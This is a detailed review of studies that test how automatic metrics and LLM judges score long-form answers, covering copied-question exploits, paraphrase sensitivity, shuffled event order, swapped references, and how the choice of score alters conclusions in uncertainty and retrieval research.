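Agreement with human ratings shows how often a score goes wrong but rarely shows why. If ROUGE-L ranks one long answer higher and an expert prefers another, the two answers probably differ in length, wording, content and accuracy. An experimenter can instead change one thing in a text. Rewriting an answer without changing its meaning should not change its score, and making a true answer false should lower it. The experimenter knows the right result in advance, so a failure points to the change that caused it.

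Altered texts can be unlike anything a real system writes. These experiments show that a score can fail in a particular way, but not how often it does so in normal use.

### Random passages and copied questions

In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) tested their own system, which had the highest score on a public leaderboard for ELI5. The system looked up seven Wikipedia passages for each question before writing an answer. When they replaced these passages with random ones, the system's ROUGE-L fell only from 24.4 to 24.2 on a scale of 0 to 100.

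Taken alone, this result doesn't count against ROUGE-L, because people hardly noticed a difference either. When they compared the two sets of answers, 40% preferred the answer written with relevant passages, 33% the one written with random passages, and 27% had no preference. The system apparently made little use of its passages. It may not have needed them, since at least 81% of a sample of ELI5's validation questions had a close paraphrase in the training data. The experiment does show that a high ROUGE-L score is no evidence that a system's lookup step works.

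The more damaging experiment for ROUGE-L compared real systems with good human answers and with text that makes no attempt to answer the question. In the table, RAG and BART + DPR are earlier systems that also looked up passages. Some rows have only validation scores because the benchmark's test answers were hidden.

| Text scored | ROUGE-L, validation | ROUGE-L, test |
|---|---|---|
| A random answer from the training data | 16.2 | 15.5 |
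| The question, copied five times | 20.0 | 16.9 |
| RAG | 16.1 | 14.1 |
| BART + DPR | 18.5 | 17.4 |
| The new system | 24.4 | 23.2 |
| The longest human answer | 21.2 | – |
| The two most similar human answers, scored against each other | 26.2 | – |

Copying the question as the answer scored higher than both earlier systems on the validation questions and higher than RAG on the test questions. A random answer to another question scored level with RAG on the validation questions and higher than RAG on the test questions.

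Under the ROUGE-L formula, repeating the question raises the score in two ways. A single copy can match words in the reference only in the question's own order. With five copies, the match can start again in each one, so a word like "the" can count up to five times. The copies also bring a short text closer to the length of the reference, which raises the highest score it can get.

Length probably helped the new system too. Its answers averaged 187 words, compared with 59 for sample answers from a BART model, and cutting them short lowered their ROUGE-L.

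The longest human answer scored about three points lower than the system's answer, but when people compared the two, 68% preferred the human answer and 14% preferred the system's. The raters said afterwards that both answers were often fluent but one eventually drifted off topic. Most of the raters were computer science students who knew little about many of the topics, so their preferences are better evidence of relevance than of accuracy.

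One example in the paper is a question about shielding electronics. The human answer scored 18.6, and an unrelated answer about "fast lanes" and "slow lanes" scored 19.4. An answer written with random passages, which kept repeating that shielding is expensive, scored 24.8.

One reason to expect low scores for the human answers is that each question had about 12 of them, and Reddit users can read earlier answers and may deliberately add something different. But this is also a reason not to measure quality by similarity to one of those answers. On the validation questions, only about six points separate the copied question from the two most similar human answers, which leaves little room to tell good systems from bad ones.

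The systems in the table are five years old, and current models write far better answers. But the ROUGE-L formula hasn't changed, so a copied question would still score about as high as it did then.

### Rewording and padding

A trained model like AlignScore should cope better with rewording, but in the rewriting test by Mujahid and colleagues it was among the least stable scores. GPT-4o edited human-written texts in seven ways. Here are some of AlignScore's averages for summaries of legal judgments and for long answers about computer science papers:

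| Edit | Legal summaries | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Paraphrased | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Made more concise | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Split into simpler sentences | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Unrelated sentence from the source added | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Reworded with negations | 0.38 | 0.20 |

Paraphrasing lowered the average score of the legal summaries by 0.14, from just above a threshold of 0.5 to well below it. Mistakes by GPT-4o are unlikely to explain the drop, since an automatic check found a contradiction in only 0.4% of the paraphrased sentences. The scores of the long answers hardly changed, but they were already so low that they had little room to fall.

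The edits with negations are harder to interpret. GPT-4o was supposed to use negations that keep the meaning, such as "not inexpensive" for "expensive", but the automatic check found contradictions in more than half of the sentences. Mujahid and colleagues think this is mostly because the check assessed sentences one at a time. In the example they print, however, a statement that certain programs learn from observations was changed to say that they do not. If many of the edits are like this, the scores should fall. Bespoke-MiniCheck's average on the legal summaries fell from 0.84 to 0.40, which may be the right response, and AlignScore, whose score on the long answers stayed steady, may have failed to detect the contradictions.

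Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, compared summaries that contained errors with versions that people had corrected. A good score should rise when someone fixes the error, and AlignScore did. But for most of the six scores in the study, including AlignScore, leaving the error in and adding a random sentence from the source often raised the score by at least as much. AlignScore averages over sentences, so adding a sentence that the source supports can raise the average even though the error remains.

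Averaging can't explain everything they found, though. They also added sentences with no content, such as "The summary entails the information the document discusses." In one example, which they admit they picked for effect, this raised a one-sentence summary's AlignScore from 0.33 to 0.76. Averaging 0.33 with a perfect 1 gives only 0.67, so the extra sentence must have changed how the model scored the original one, perhaps because the software didn't separate the two.

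Across all the summaries, adding such phrases typically raised the scores from trained models by 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as correcting an error did. The scores from GPT-4o-mini, used as an LLM judge, hardly changed.

### True statements in a misleading order

A text can also mislead when every sentence in it is true. Take this account, simplified from an example in Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*:

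"Mike was violent towards Amy. Amy left Mike. Amy went out with John."

Now move the last sentence to the front:

"Amy went out with John. Mike was violent towards Amy. Amy left Mike."

All three events happened, but the second version makes Mike's violence look like a reaction to the evening with John. An answer about the causes of a war or the steps of a medical treatment could mislead in the same way.

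Zheng and colleagues built a benchmark called MontageLie out of accounts like the second one. They started with 1,303 human-written summaries of television episodes and books, and used GPT-4o-mini to turn each summary into false accounts in three steps:

1. List the events in the order in which they happened.
2. Shuffle the list.
3. Write a new account one event at a time, treating each event as happening after the ones before it.

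The third step matters because a writer can tell events out of order, as in a flashback, without saying anything false. The false accounts present the shuffled order as the real order of events.

The difficulty depends on how many pairs of events a false account puts in the wrong order. Six events make 15 pairs. An easy false account reverses 12 or 13 of them, and one at the hardest level reverses only one or two. Two annotators, one of them an author of the paper, checked 200 of the false accounts. They judged that at least 96% at each level had a different meaning from the original, and that at least 98% left the events themselves unchanged.

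Each method then scored the true and false accounts against the full transcript or book text. The table shows AUROC, where 0.5 is chance:

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hardest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| AlignScore | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| FActScore | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
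| DoveScore | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.65 |

FActScore (2023) has a language model split a text into very short facts and check each one against the source. The score is the share of facts the source supports. Every individual fact in the false account about Amy is true, so FActScore should give the account a perfect score. AlignScore has the same problem with whole sentences.

AlignScore's small lead over FActScore may come from checking larger pieces of text. Checking a whole sentence can catch the false order of events in one like "Mike became violent after Amy went out with John". Splitting that sentence into two facts removes the word "after" and therefore the error.

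The results for AlignScore, FActScore and ROUGE-L barely change with the level of difficulty. If these methods were detecting the changed order, they should do better when more events are out of place. The limited success of AlignScore and ROUGE-L may instead come from small differences in wording, since GPT-4o-mini wrote the false accounts and people wrote the original summaries.

ROUGE-L depends on word order, but it still failed because the sources are much longer than the accounts, averaging about 4,200 words compared with about 259. In such a long source, most sequences of common words appear in the right order somewhere, so moving an event hardly changes the length of the match. ROUGE-1, which ignores word order, also scored 0.54. If the ground truth were the original summary instead, ROUGE-L would probably give the shuffled accounts lower scores, but it would also penalise a truthful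 account that starts with the ending.

GPT-4o-mini did better as a judge because it read the whole account at once. Having it check each fact separately, as FActScore does, lowered AUROC from 0.64 to 0.50. Even as a judge, it was only slightly better than chance on the hardest accounts, and language models with fewer than 4 billion parameters were close to chance at every level. The study didn't include the strongest judges, and current ones may do much better.

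### DoveScore

Zheng and colleagues also propose a method, DoveScore, that still checks individual facts but adds a check of their order. It separates events ("Amy left Mike") from descriptions that don't depend on time ("Amy is a nurse"). A language model checks all of them against the source, then puts the supported events in order twice, once according to the source and once according to the account. The score is

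DoveScore = α·E·O + (1 − α)·D

where

- α is the share of the facts that are events
- E is the share of the events that the source supports
- O is the share of event pairs that are in the right order
- D is the share of the descriptions that the source supports.

Suppose the account about Amy contains one true description in addition to its three events. Then α is 0.75, and E and D are both 1. In the misleading version, the evening with John comes before both the violence and the break-up, so two of the three pairs are in the wrong order and O is 1/3. DoveScore is therefore 0.75 × 1/3 + 0.25 = 0.50, while the share of supported facts is still 1.00. For the true version, both scores are 1.00.

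DoveScore's average AUROC was almost nine points higher than AlignScore's, the best result among the methods that check a text piece by piece. But it was only one point higher than GPT-4o-mini's when that model judged the whole account, and slightly lower on the hardest accounts. DoveScore's main advantage over the plain judge is that it can show whether an account lost points for unsupported facts or for putting facts in the wrong order.

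The ordering step is the weakest part, and Zheng and colleagues identify it as needing further work. The model has to infer when each event happened according to the account, because relying on sentence order would penalise a truthful flashback.

### Judges that rely on what they already know

An LLM judge can also go wrong because of what it learned in training, which is all it can rely on when there is no reference. In *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025), 11 judges marked other models' answers right or wrong without a reference. The judges did better on questions they had answered correctly themselves. On a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash's F1 for identifying correct answers was 91 on the questions it had got right and 35 on the ones it had got wrong.

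Both missing knowledge and leniency contribute to that gap. On this set, the judges marked 11 to 22 percentage points more answers correct than actually were. This leniency lowers grading accuracy more on hard questions, where more of the answers are wrong. Still, when a judge used its own answer as the reference, its success at grading followed its success at answering much more closely, with the average correlation rising by 0.35.

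A reference from someone else should make the judge's own knowledge unnecessary. To test this, *Judging Against the Reference* replaced correct references with wrong ones. The experiment used about 3,450 questions from four datasets and 13 judges. Take the question of who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 World Cup, for which the correct reference is Gianluigi Buffon. There were two main kinds of swap:

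- A random swap uses another answer of the same type from the same dataset. Here it was Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer.
- A plausible swap uses a believable mistake written by GPT-5. Here it was Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper.

The researchers kept only swaps that contradicted the judge's own answer. GPT-4o then wrote one answer in full sentences to match the original reference and another to match the swapped one. Two references and two answers make four pairings, and the judge should accept an answer only when it matches the reference in front of it. The table shows how often three judges gave the right verdict after random swaps on SciQ, a dataset of science questions:

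| Reference | Answer | Right verdict | GPT-4o | Qwen-3-30B, thinking mode | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | True | Correct | 96.3% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Original | False | Incorrect | 97.6% | 98.6% | 95.2% |
| Swapped | False, matches the reference | Correct | 14.0% | 94.4% | 98.8% |
| Swapped | True, doesn't match the reference | Incorrect | 85.5% | 74.6% | 91.8% |

The main results in the paper average over the two answers. By that measure, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% with the original references to 49.8% with the swapped ones, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. (The first two rows for GPT-4o actually average 97.0%, which the paper doesn't explain, but the difference is too small to matter.)

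GPT-4o usually rejected the true answer in the last row, so it wasn't ignoring the swapped reference and grading only from its own knowledge. It also rejected 86% of the false answers that matched the reference, so it wasn't grading only from the reference either. It apparently accepted an answer only if the answer agreed with both, and therefore rejected nearly everything.

Qwen-3-30B in thinking mode, where the model reasons at length before answering, mostly made the opposite mistake, accepting about a quarter of the true answers that didn't match the swapped reference.

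### What makes the problem better or worse

Plausible swaps lowered accuracy less than random ones. On SciQ, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 22 points with plausible swaps and by 49 with random ones. Accuracy also fell more when the swapped reference was a famous person than when it was an obscure one, and it fell less for facts that change quickly. This suggests that judges rely on their own knowledge most where it is strongest.

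In another version of the experiment, the swapped reference was the judge's own mistaken answer. The loss in accuracy almost disappeared, so the judges could follow a swapped reference when it didn't contradict them. This is a little puzzling, because the original reference did contradict the judge's answer on these questions, so a judge that relied on its own knowledge should have done worse with the original. Perhaps the judges weren't sure of their answers to these questions.

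Changing the prompt helped only partly. Telling GPT-4o to use only the reference reduced its loss on SciQ from 49 points to 34. Asking it to explain its reasoning first increased the loss to 66 points, although it reduced the loss when the swaps were plausible. In one example, the question was about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and the reference had been swapped from Shere Khan to Bing Russell. The judge noted that the reference was wrong, gave the right name, and marked the answer that matched the reference as incorrect. The researchers read 50 cases where reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and the judge had overridden the reference in all of them.

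The paper concludes that the weakness persists in larger models and is a fundamental limitation of current judges. Its own results give a more mixed picture. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each judge lost with random swaps:

| Judge | NQ-Open | SciQ | PopQA | FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 48.7 | 27.1 | 32.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.2 | 41.1 | 13.0 | 24.8 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 23.7 | 44.3 | 11.9 | 23.2 |
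| Qwen-3-30B | 28.9 | 49.3 | 13.0 | 28.4 |
| Qwen-3-4B, thinking mode | 14.6 | 40.0 | 3.4 | 10.5 |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking mode | 7.2 | 13.8 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

Without thinking mode, the larger Qwen model did slightly worse than the smaller one, which supports the paper's claim about size. In thinking mode, the larger model did much better than the smaller one, and GPT-5 lost less than three points on every dataset. The weakness therefore looks more like a problem with particular models than with LLM judges in general. Still, the 14-point loss on SciQ is substantial, and the weakness could affect evaluations that use older or cheaper judges.

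These answers were also short, each built around a single fact, so the results may not apply to a paragraph with ten claims. Ramprasad and Wallace ran a similar experiment with whole passages as the ground truth. They asked GPT-4o-mini to score true and false claims against Wikipedia articles and against versions altered to support the false claim. With the original articles, GPT-4o-mini scored an unsupported claim higher than a supported one 0.2% of the time. With the altered articles, where the unsupported claim was the true one, it did so 3.1% of the time.

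That effect is far smaller than GPT-4o's losses, possibly because a whole article is harder to dismiss than a single wrong name. But the two experiments measured different things. Scores for the supported and unsupported claims also moved closer together with the altered articles, and a count of reversals doesn't capture most of that change.

### When a judge should follow a wrong reference

*Judging Against the Reference* argues that a judge should follow the reference even when it is wrong, because "correct" here means "agrees with the reference". There are good practical reasons for this. Some facts change after a judge's training ends, so an up-to-date reference can look like a mistake. Some questions are about fiction, or about laws that differ between countries. And if a judge sometimes overrides the reference, the score depends on what the judge learned in training, which could favour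 systems trained on similar data.

A judge has the strongest reason to override the reference when the reference contains errors and the aim is to find out whether answers are true. A judge that follows a wrong reference penalises correct answers, as may have happened with CMT-Benchmark before physicists repaired it.

Sometimes the reference is right but covers only one meaning of the question. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) checked 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash by hand and found one error. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the reference covered only who plays the girl in the 2003 film. The answer was clearly about the characters instead, and the judge accepted it based on its own knowledge. The researchers counted this as an error but admitted that the answer was hard to fault.

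In the swapping experiment, the reference was always wrong and the judge could usually detect the error. In ordinary use, nobody knows in advance whether the judge or the reference is wrong. One solution is to ask the judge separately whether the answer agrees with the reference and whether the reference looks wrong. The first verdict goes into the score, and a person checks the references the judge flags. For a long answer, the judge would have to do this for each claim, since one wrong date in a reference doesn't show whether the rest is correct.

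## When the choice of score changes a study's conclusion

Most researchers who score answers do so to compare something else, such as two models or two retrieval methods. A flawed score may not distort the comparison if it affects both equally. Santilli and colleagues worked out when it does, using research on uncertainty estimation as their test case.

An uncertainty method gives each answer a number for how unsure the model is. A good method gives wrong answers higher numbers than right ones. To test a method, researchers have a model answer many questions and use a score such as ROUGE-L to decide which answers are wrong. They then compute AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a lower uncertainty than a randomly chosen incorrect one. The AUROC therefore depends on the score as well as on the uncertainty method.

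Santilli and colleagues kept the answers and the uncertainty methods the same and changed only the score. Four models with about 7 billion parameters each answered questions from four datasets, in "a single brief but complete sentence". There were eight uncertainty methods, of three kinds:

- Some use the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of its answer. Negative sequence probability multiplies them all together and puts a minus sign in front. Perplexity uses an average per token.
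- Others compare several answers to the same question. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and is high when they spread over many groups.
- Probes are small classifiers that predict from the model's internal activations whether its answer is correct.

The seven scores were ROUGE-L (as F1 and as recall), ROUGE-1, a word-overlap F1 from the SQuAD dataset, BERTScore, SentenceBERT (which compares numerical representations of whole texts), AlignScore and Qwen2.5-72B as an LLM judge.

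### How a threshold changes the labels

The labels that AUROC needs depend on the threshold. Suppose the question is who painted the Mona Lisa, and the reference is "Leonardo da Vinci". Here is how ROUGE-L F1 labels four invented answers:

| Generated answer | Is it right? | Words | F1 | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardo da Pistoia did. | No | 4 | 4/7 = 0.57 | correct | correct |
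| Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa. | Yes | 7 | 6/10 = 0.60 | correct | correct |
| The Mona Lisa was painted by Leonardo da Vinci in the early sixteenth century. | Yes | 14 | 6/17 = 0.35 | correct | incorrect |
| The Mona Lisa, a portrait of Lisa del Giocondo now in the Louvre, is the work of Leonardo da Vinci. | Yes | 20 | 6/23 = 0.26 | incorrect | incorrect |

Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 changes the third answer's label from correct to incorrect. No threshold labels all four answers correctly, because the wrong answer scores higher than two of the correct ones. ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1 does label them all correctly, because only the three correct answers contain the whole reference.

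The problem is worse with shorter references. With a one-word reference, even a threshold of 0.3 rejects any correct answer longer than five words, which includes most complete sentences. A very low threshold accepts those sentences, but also accepts wrong answers that happen to share a word with the reference.

Santilli and colleagues found that the best threshold for ROUGE-L F1 varied between datasets and depended heavily on how wordy the answers were. Some thresholds gave nearly every answer the same label, so the labels had almost no agreement with human judgments. The threshold mattered much less for AlignScore and ROUGE-L recall.

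Published sources can disagree about which threshold a study used. Santilli and colleagues list a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.5 for the 2023 paper on semantic entropy, while *Position* (2026), a critique of uncertainty research, gives 0.3.

### Random errors and shared errors

Suppose a score makes mistakes that have nothing to do with the uncertainty method. Let a be the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct, and b the share labelled incorrect that really are incorrect. The formula in Santilli and colleagues' appendix then simplifies to

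measured AUROC − 0.5 = (true AUROC − 0.5) × (a + b − 1)

If a and b are both 0.9, a method's true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74, and one of 0.70 as 0.66. Both values move towards 0.5 and the gap narrows, but the better method still scores higher. This holds for any a and b that add up to more than 1, given enough answers. In a small sample, random errors can favour one method.

The result is different if the same factor affects both the score's errors and the uncertainty method. For example, an uncertainty method might treat longer answers as less certain. In the Mona Lisa table, the only wrong answer is also the shortest, so this method's true AUROC is 0, the worst possible. But with the ROUGE-L labels, at either threshold, every answer labelled correct is shorter than every answer labelled incorrect, so the measured AUROC is a perfect 1. The four answers were invented and show the largest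 possible effect, but the mechanism is the same in real data.

Some uncertainty methods also depend on length. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.9, the sequence probability is 0.35 for a 10-token answer and 0.12 for a 20-token one. Negative sequence probability therefore assigns more uncertainty to the longer answer, while perplexity is the same for both. ROUGE-L F1 also tends to fall as an answer gets longer than its reference. When this causes a long correct answer to be marked wrong, negative sequence probability scores better for having assigned it high uncertainty.

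In the experiment, the ranking of the uncertainty methods changed with the score, and negative sequence probability, perplexity and the probes moved substantially. Plain answer length did about as well as real uncertainty methods under ROUGE-L F1 and the other scores based on word overlap or embeddings, but it came last under AlignScore and the LLM judge. Someone using ROUGE-L F1 could therefore conclude that counting words is a decent way to find a model's mistakes, which someone using AlignScore on the same answers would reject.

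The human ratings described earlier agreed most with AlignScore and the LLM judge, followed by ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1. The rankings of uncertainty methods were fairly stable under these three scores. The annotators judged whether an answer meant the same as the reference and were told that extra detail was acceptable, so a score that penalises length was bound to disagree with them. All 450 rated answers also came from one model, Qwen2.5-7B, so agreement might differ for models with another style.

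Length is the most obvious factor that can affect both the uncertainty estimate and the score. Santilli and colleagues suggest that rare words could be another, since they may make a model less certain and also reduce the overlap with a reference. An LLM judge can create the same problem if it also helps estimate the uncertainty, because its mistakes can then affect both. Something close to this happened in Santilli and colleagues' own study, where they trained one of the probes on labels from the LLM judge that also scored the answers. The probe may have learned to predict the judge's mistakes along with the real errors.

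### When length is a real signal

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found similar reversals with a partly different set of methods. It compared ROUGE-L F1, at a threshold of 0.3, with GPT-4o-mini as a judge. The table shows each method's AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B on NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries, and its correlation with answer length for that model. Eigenscore, eRank and LogDet use the model's internal activations.

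| Method | AUROC, ROUGE-L | AUROC, LLM judge | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.825 | 0.632 | 0.763 |
| Eigenscore | 0.816 | 0.686 | 0.826 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.778 | 0.742 | 0.436 |
| Perplexity | 0.709 | 0.700 | 0.841 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.521 | 0.605 | 0.305 |
| LogDet | 0.511 | 0.515 | −0.185 |

Changing the score moved eRank from first place to fourth and put semantic entropy first. The results of eRank and Eigenscore fell the most, and both methods correlated strongly with answer length, which fits Santilli and colleagues' account. But perplexity correlated with length even more strongly and its results hardly fell, so length can't be the whole explanation.

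The paper's abstract reports drops of "up to 45.9%". That figure is for perplexity with a Mistral model, where AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. Dividing the drop by the starting value, as is usual, gives 31%.

The two scores agreed more closely when the models first saw five examples of the expected short answers. For Llama, the average gap for eRank shrank from 0.127 to 0.029. This is consistent with the threshold problem, since answers about as long as the references are less likely to be rejected for their length.

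Length did much better under the judge here than in Santilli and colleagues' study, where it came last. With the five examples, the length of a single Mistral answer had an average AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.635 for perplexity and 0.732 for semantic entropy. Wrong answers tended to be longer in these data. The studies used different prompts and mostly different models, which may explain the difference in how length performed.

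A method that depends on length is therefore not necessarily bad. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025), a procedure for removing the effect of length from uncertainty scores, removes the whole trend only when quality doesn't depend on length. Otherwise, it uses quality labels to estimate how much of the trend is real.

Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, measured how much a researcher could gain by choosing a convenient score. They ranked 14 methods using an average over several LLM judges, then looked for the score and settings that made each method look best. G-NLL, a method that relies on a single answer, was among the top three 38% of the time with the averaged judges and 69% of the time with its most favorable score and settings. For answer length, the share rose from 31% to 56%. Length did reasonably well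 even with the averaged judges, which again suggests that it carries some real information.

They propose computing AUROC separately with several judges and prompts, then averaging the results. Using four judges instead of one roughly halved the random variation. They also recommend tasks such as programming, where a program can check the answer exactly without a judge.

### Why the result may not carry over to long answers

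Each question in Santilli and colleagues' study has a single short answer, so the results don't show that AlignScore is a valid measure of correctness for open-ended questions.

Open questions could create a new shared bias. Suppose someone asks how to sleep better. A model that can produce many good answers may give different advice each time, so semantic entropy is high. Each answer is also likely to differ from the single reference answer, so AlignScore is low. Semantic entropy would then seem to have detected errors, although all the advice may be good. Santilli and colleagues didn't test this, but it follows from their argument that any shared cause can distort the ranking.

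A long answer can also be partly right, and a single label for the whole answer hides that. In a small check for *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), one of the researchers compared pairs of answers. ROUGE-L, AlignScore and an LLM judge all seemed suitable for short answers, but judging the correctness of long ones was "substantially more challenging". In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) adapted uncertainty methods designed for short answers and found them less effective on long ones.

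Studies can avoid this problem by using tasks that have only one correct long output. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) introduces a benchmark of such tasks, so a judge's mistakes can't distort the results. However, these tasks are quite unlike explanatory questions, such as why people go bald.

### A LongEval-RAG study: a different winner

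Retrieval-augmented systems look up documents and write an answer from them, so a score that depends on wording can misrepresent how well the lookup works. *Candidate-Constrained Retrieval-Augmented Generation for LongEval-RAG* (Yang and Wu, 2026) describes entries to a competition that supplies ten documents with each question. Nugget coverage is the share of key facts that an answer contains. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded correctness and completeness against model-written reference answers.

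| System | ROUGE-L | Nugget coverage | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents split where the topic shifts | 0.167 | 0.292 | 2.596 |
| Fixed splitting, small model selects sentences | 0.157 | 0.367 | 2.681 |
| Fixed splitting, no reranking | 0.155 | 0.336 | 2.734 |
| Control, run 1 | 0.155 | 0.338 | 2.649 |
| Control, run 2 | 0.147 | 0.334 | 2.639 |

The two control runs had effectively the same settings, including the same retrieval, but their ROUGE-L scores differed by 0.008. Yang and Wu attribute this mainly to the wording of the answers. The difference is large for this study, where the scores of the nine retrieval systems in the official evaluation ranged only from 0.147 to 0.167.

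A different system ranks first on each score in the table, so the choice of score changes which system looks best. But the ROUGE-L winner led the second-best system by only 0.007, less than the difference between two runs of the same system. The lead in nugget coverage was 0.029, about seven times the difference between those two runs in nugget coverage, so it is better evidence of a real difference. One pair of runs gives only a rough estimate of the noise, and there were only 47 questions.

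The judge's preference is harder to interpret because the judge and the official evaluation used different reference answers. Their disagreement could come from the references as much as from the scoring method.

A broader conclusion survives, since all nine systems clearly beat the competition's simple baseline on every official measure in the study.

### A long-context study: mostly a different gap

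*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model answers better when given eleven complete scientific papers or only the three paragraphs most similar to the question. Answers were scored by word-level F1 and by GPT-5 as a judge, which gave 0, 0.5 or 1. The table covers the 38 questions answerable from the papers. The retrieval columns show results for the better of two ways of presenting the paragraphs.

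| Model | F1, complete papers | F1, retrieval | Judge, complete papers | Judge, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.469 | 0.390 | 0.605 | 0.553 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.471 | 0.446 | 0.671 | 0.539 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.548 | 0.477 | 0.697 | 0.566 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.446 | 0.461 | 0.592 | 0.513 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.491 | 0.442 | 0.658 | 0.539 |

Banerjee and colleagues report that the judge gave higher scores than F1 but kept the conditions in the same order. That is nearly true here, since complete papers score best for all five models under the judge and for four under F1. The exception under F1 is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tends to elaborate on yes-or-no answers. If the reference is "Yes" and the answer is "Yes" plus nine words of explanation, F1 is 2/11, or 0.18, while the judge can give full marks.

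The order is less stable across all 50 questions, which include 12 that the papers couldn't answer. For three of the five models, complete papers rank first under the judge but not under F1, so "the same order" is too strong. Including those 12 questions can matter more than the choice of score. With GPT-5, retrieval wins across all 50 questions but loses on the 38 answerable ones, whichever score is used. Systems with retrieval refused to answer more often, which was correct on the other 12 questions.

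A larger test with three open-weight models supports the main conclusion. On 150 answerable questions, every model scored higher with complete papers, by 0.03 to 0.17 under F1 and by 0.07 to 0.24 under the judge. In this study, the choice of score mostly changed the size of the advantage.

### A German study: one finding in doubt

*Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hauck, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) examined whether a model answers German questions better if it also reasons in German. The questions were about the world of a German role-playing game, and the model had to look up information to answer them. An LLM judge rated each answer from 1 to 5 by comparing it with the correct answer and the source text.

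One question was which kind of dragon nests in certain coastal mountains. The system gave the right name and quoted the sentence that proved it. The LLM judge scored the answer 1, while a person scored it 4. Hauck and colleagues suspect that the quoted sentence led the judge to find a contradiction.

One of the researchers rated 50 answers by hand. The ratings matched the judge's exactly in 66% of cases and were within one point in 90%. In four of the five larger disagreements, the judge gave a 1 to an answer that the researcher rated 3 or 4. Such mistakes matter mainly when they affect some conditions more than others, which could happen here because the judge also tended to give longer answers lower ratings.

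Reasoning in German beat reasoning in French by 3.70 to 3.49 on 585 simple questions. A bias against long answers can't easily explain this, because the German-reasoning answers were slightly longer (85 words against 82). Human ratings on 30 harder questions were also higher for German, by 2.89 to 2.78, but this is weak support because only one of the three reviewers gave the two conditions different averages.

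Hauck and colleagues' other main finding, that reasoning helps only when a question requires combining several passages, is less secure. On the simple questions, the judge gave its highest average, 3.90, to the model with reasoning switched off, which also wrote the shortest answers (64 words). They accept that the judge's preference for short answers probably explains part of this. On the harder questions, the model with reasoning switched off tied for the lowest human rating among the systems with retrieval. Their conclusion may be right, but both the questions and the raters changed between the two tests, so the reversal could also come partly from replacing the judge with people. To tell these explanations apart, people would have to rate the answers to the simple questions too.
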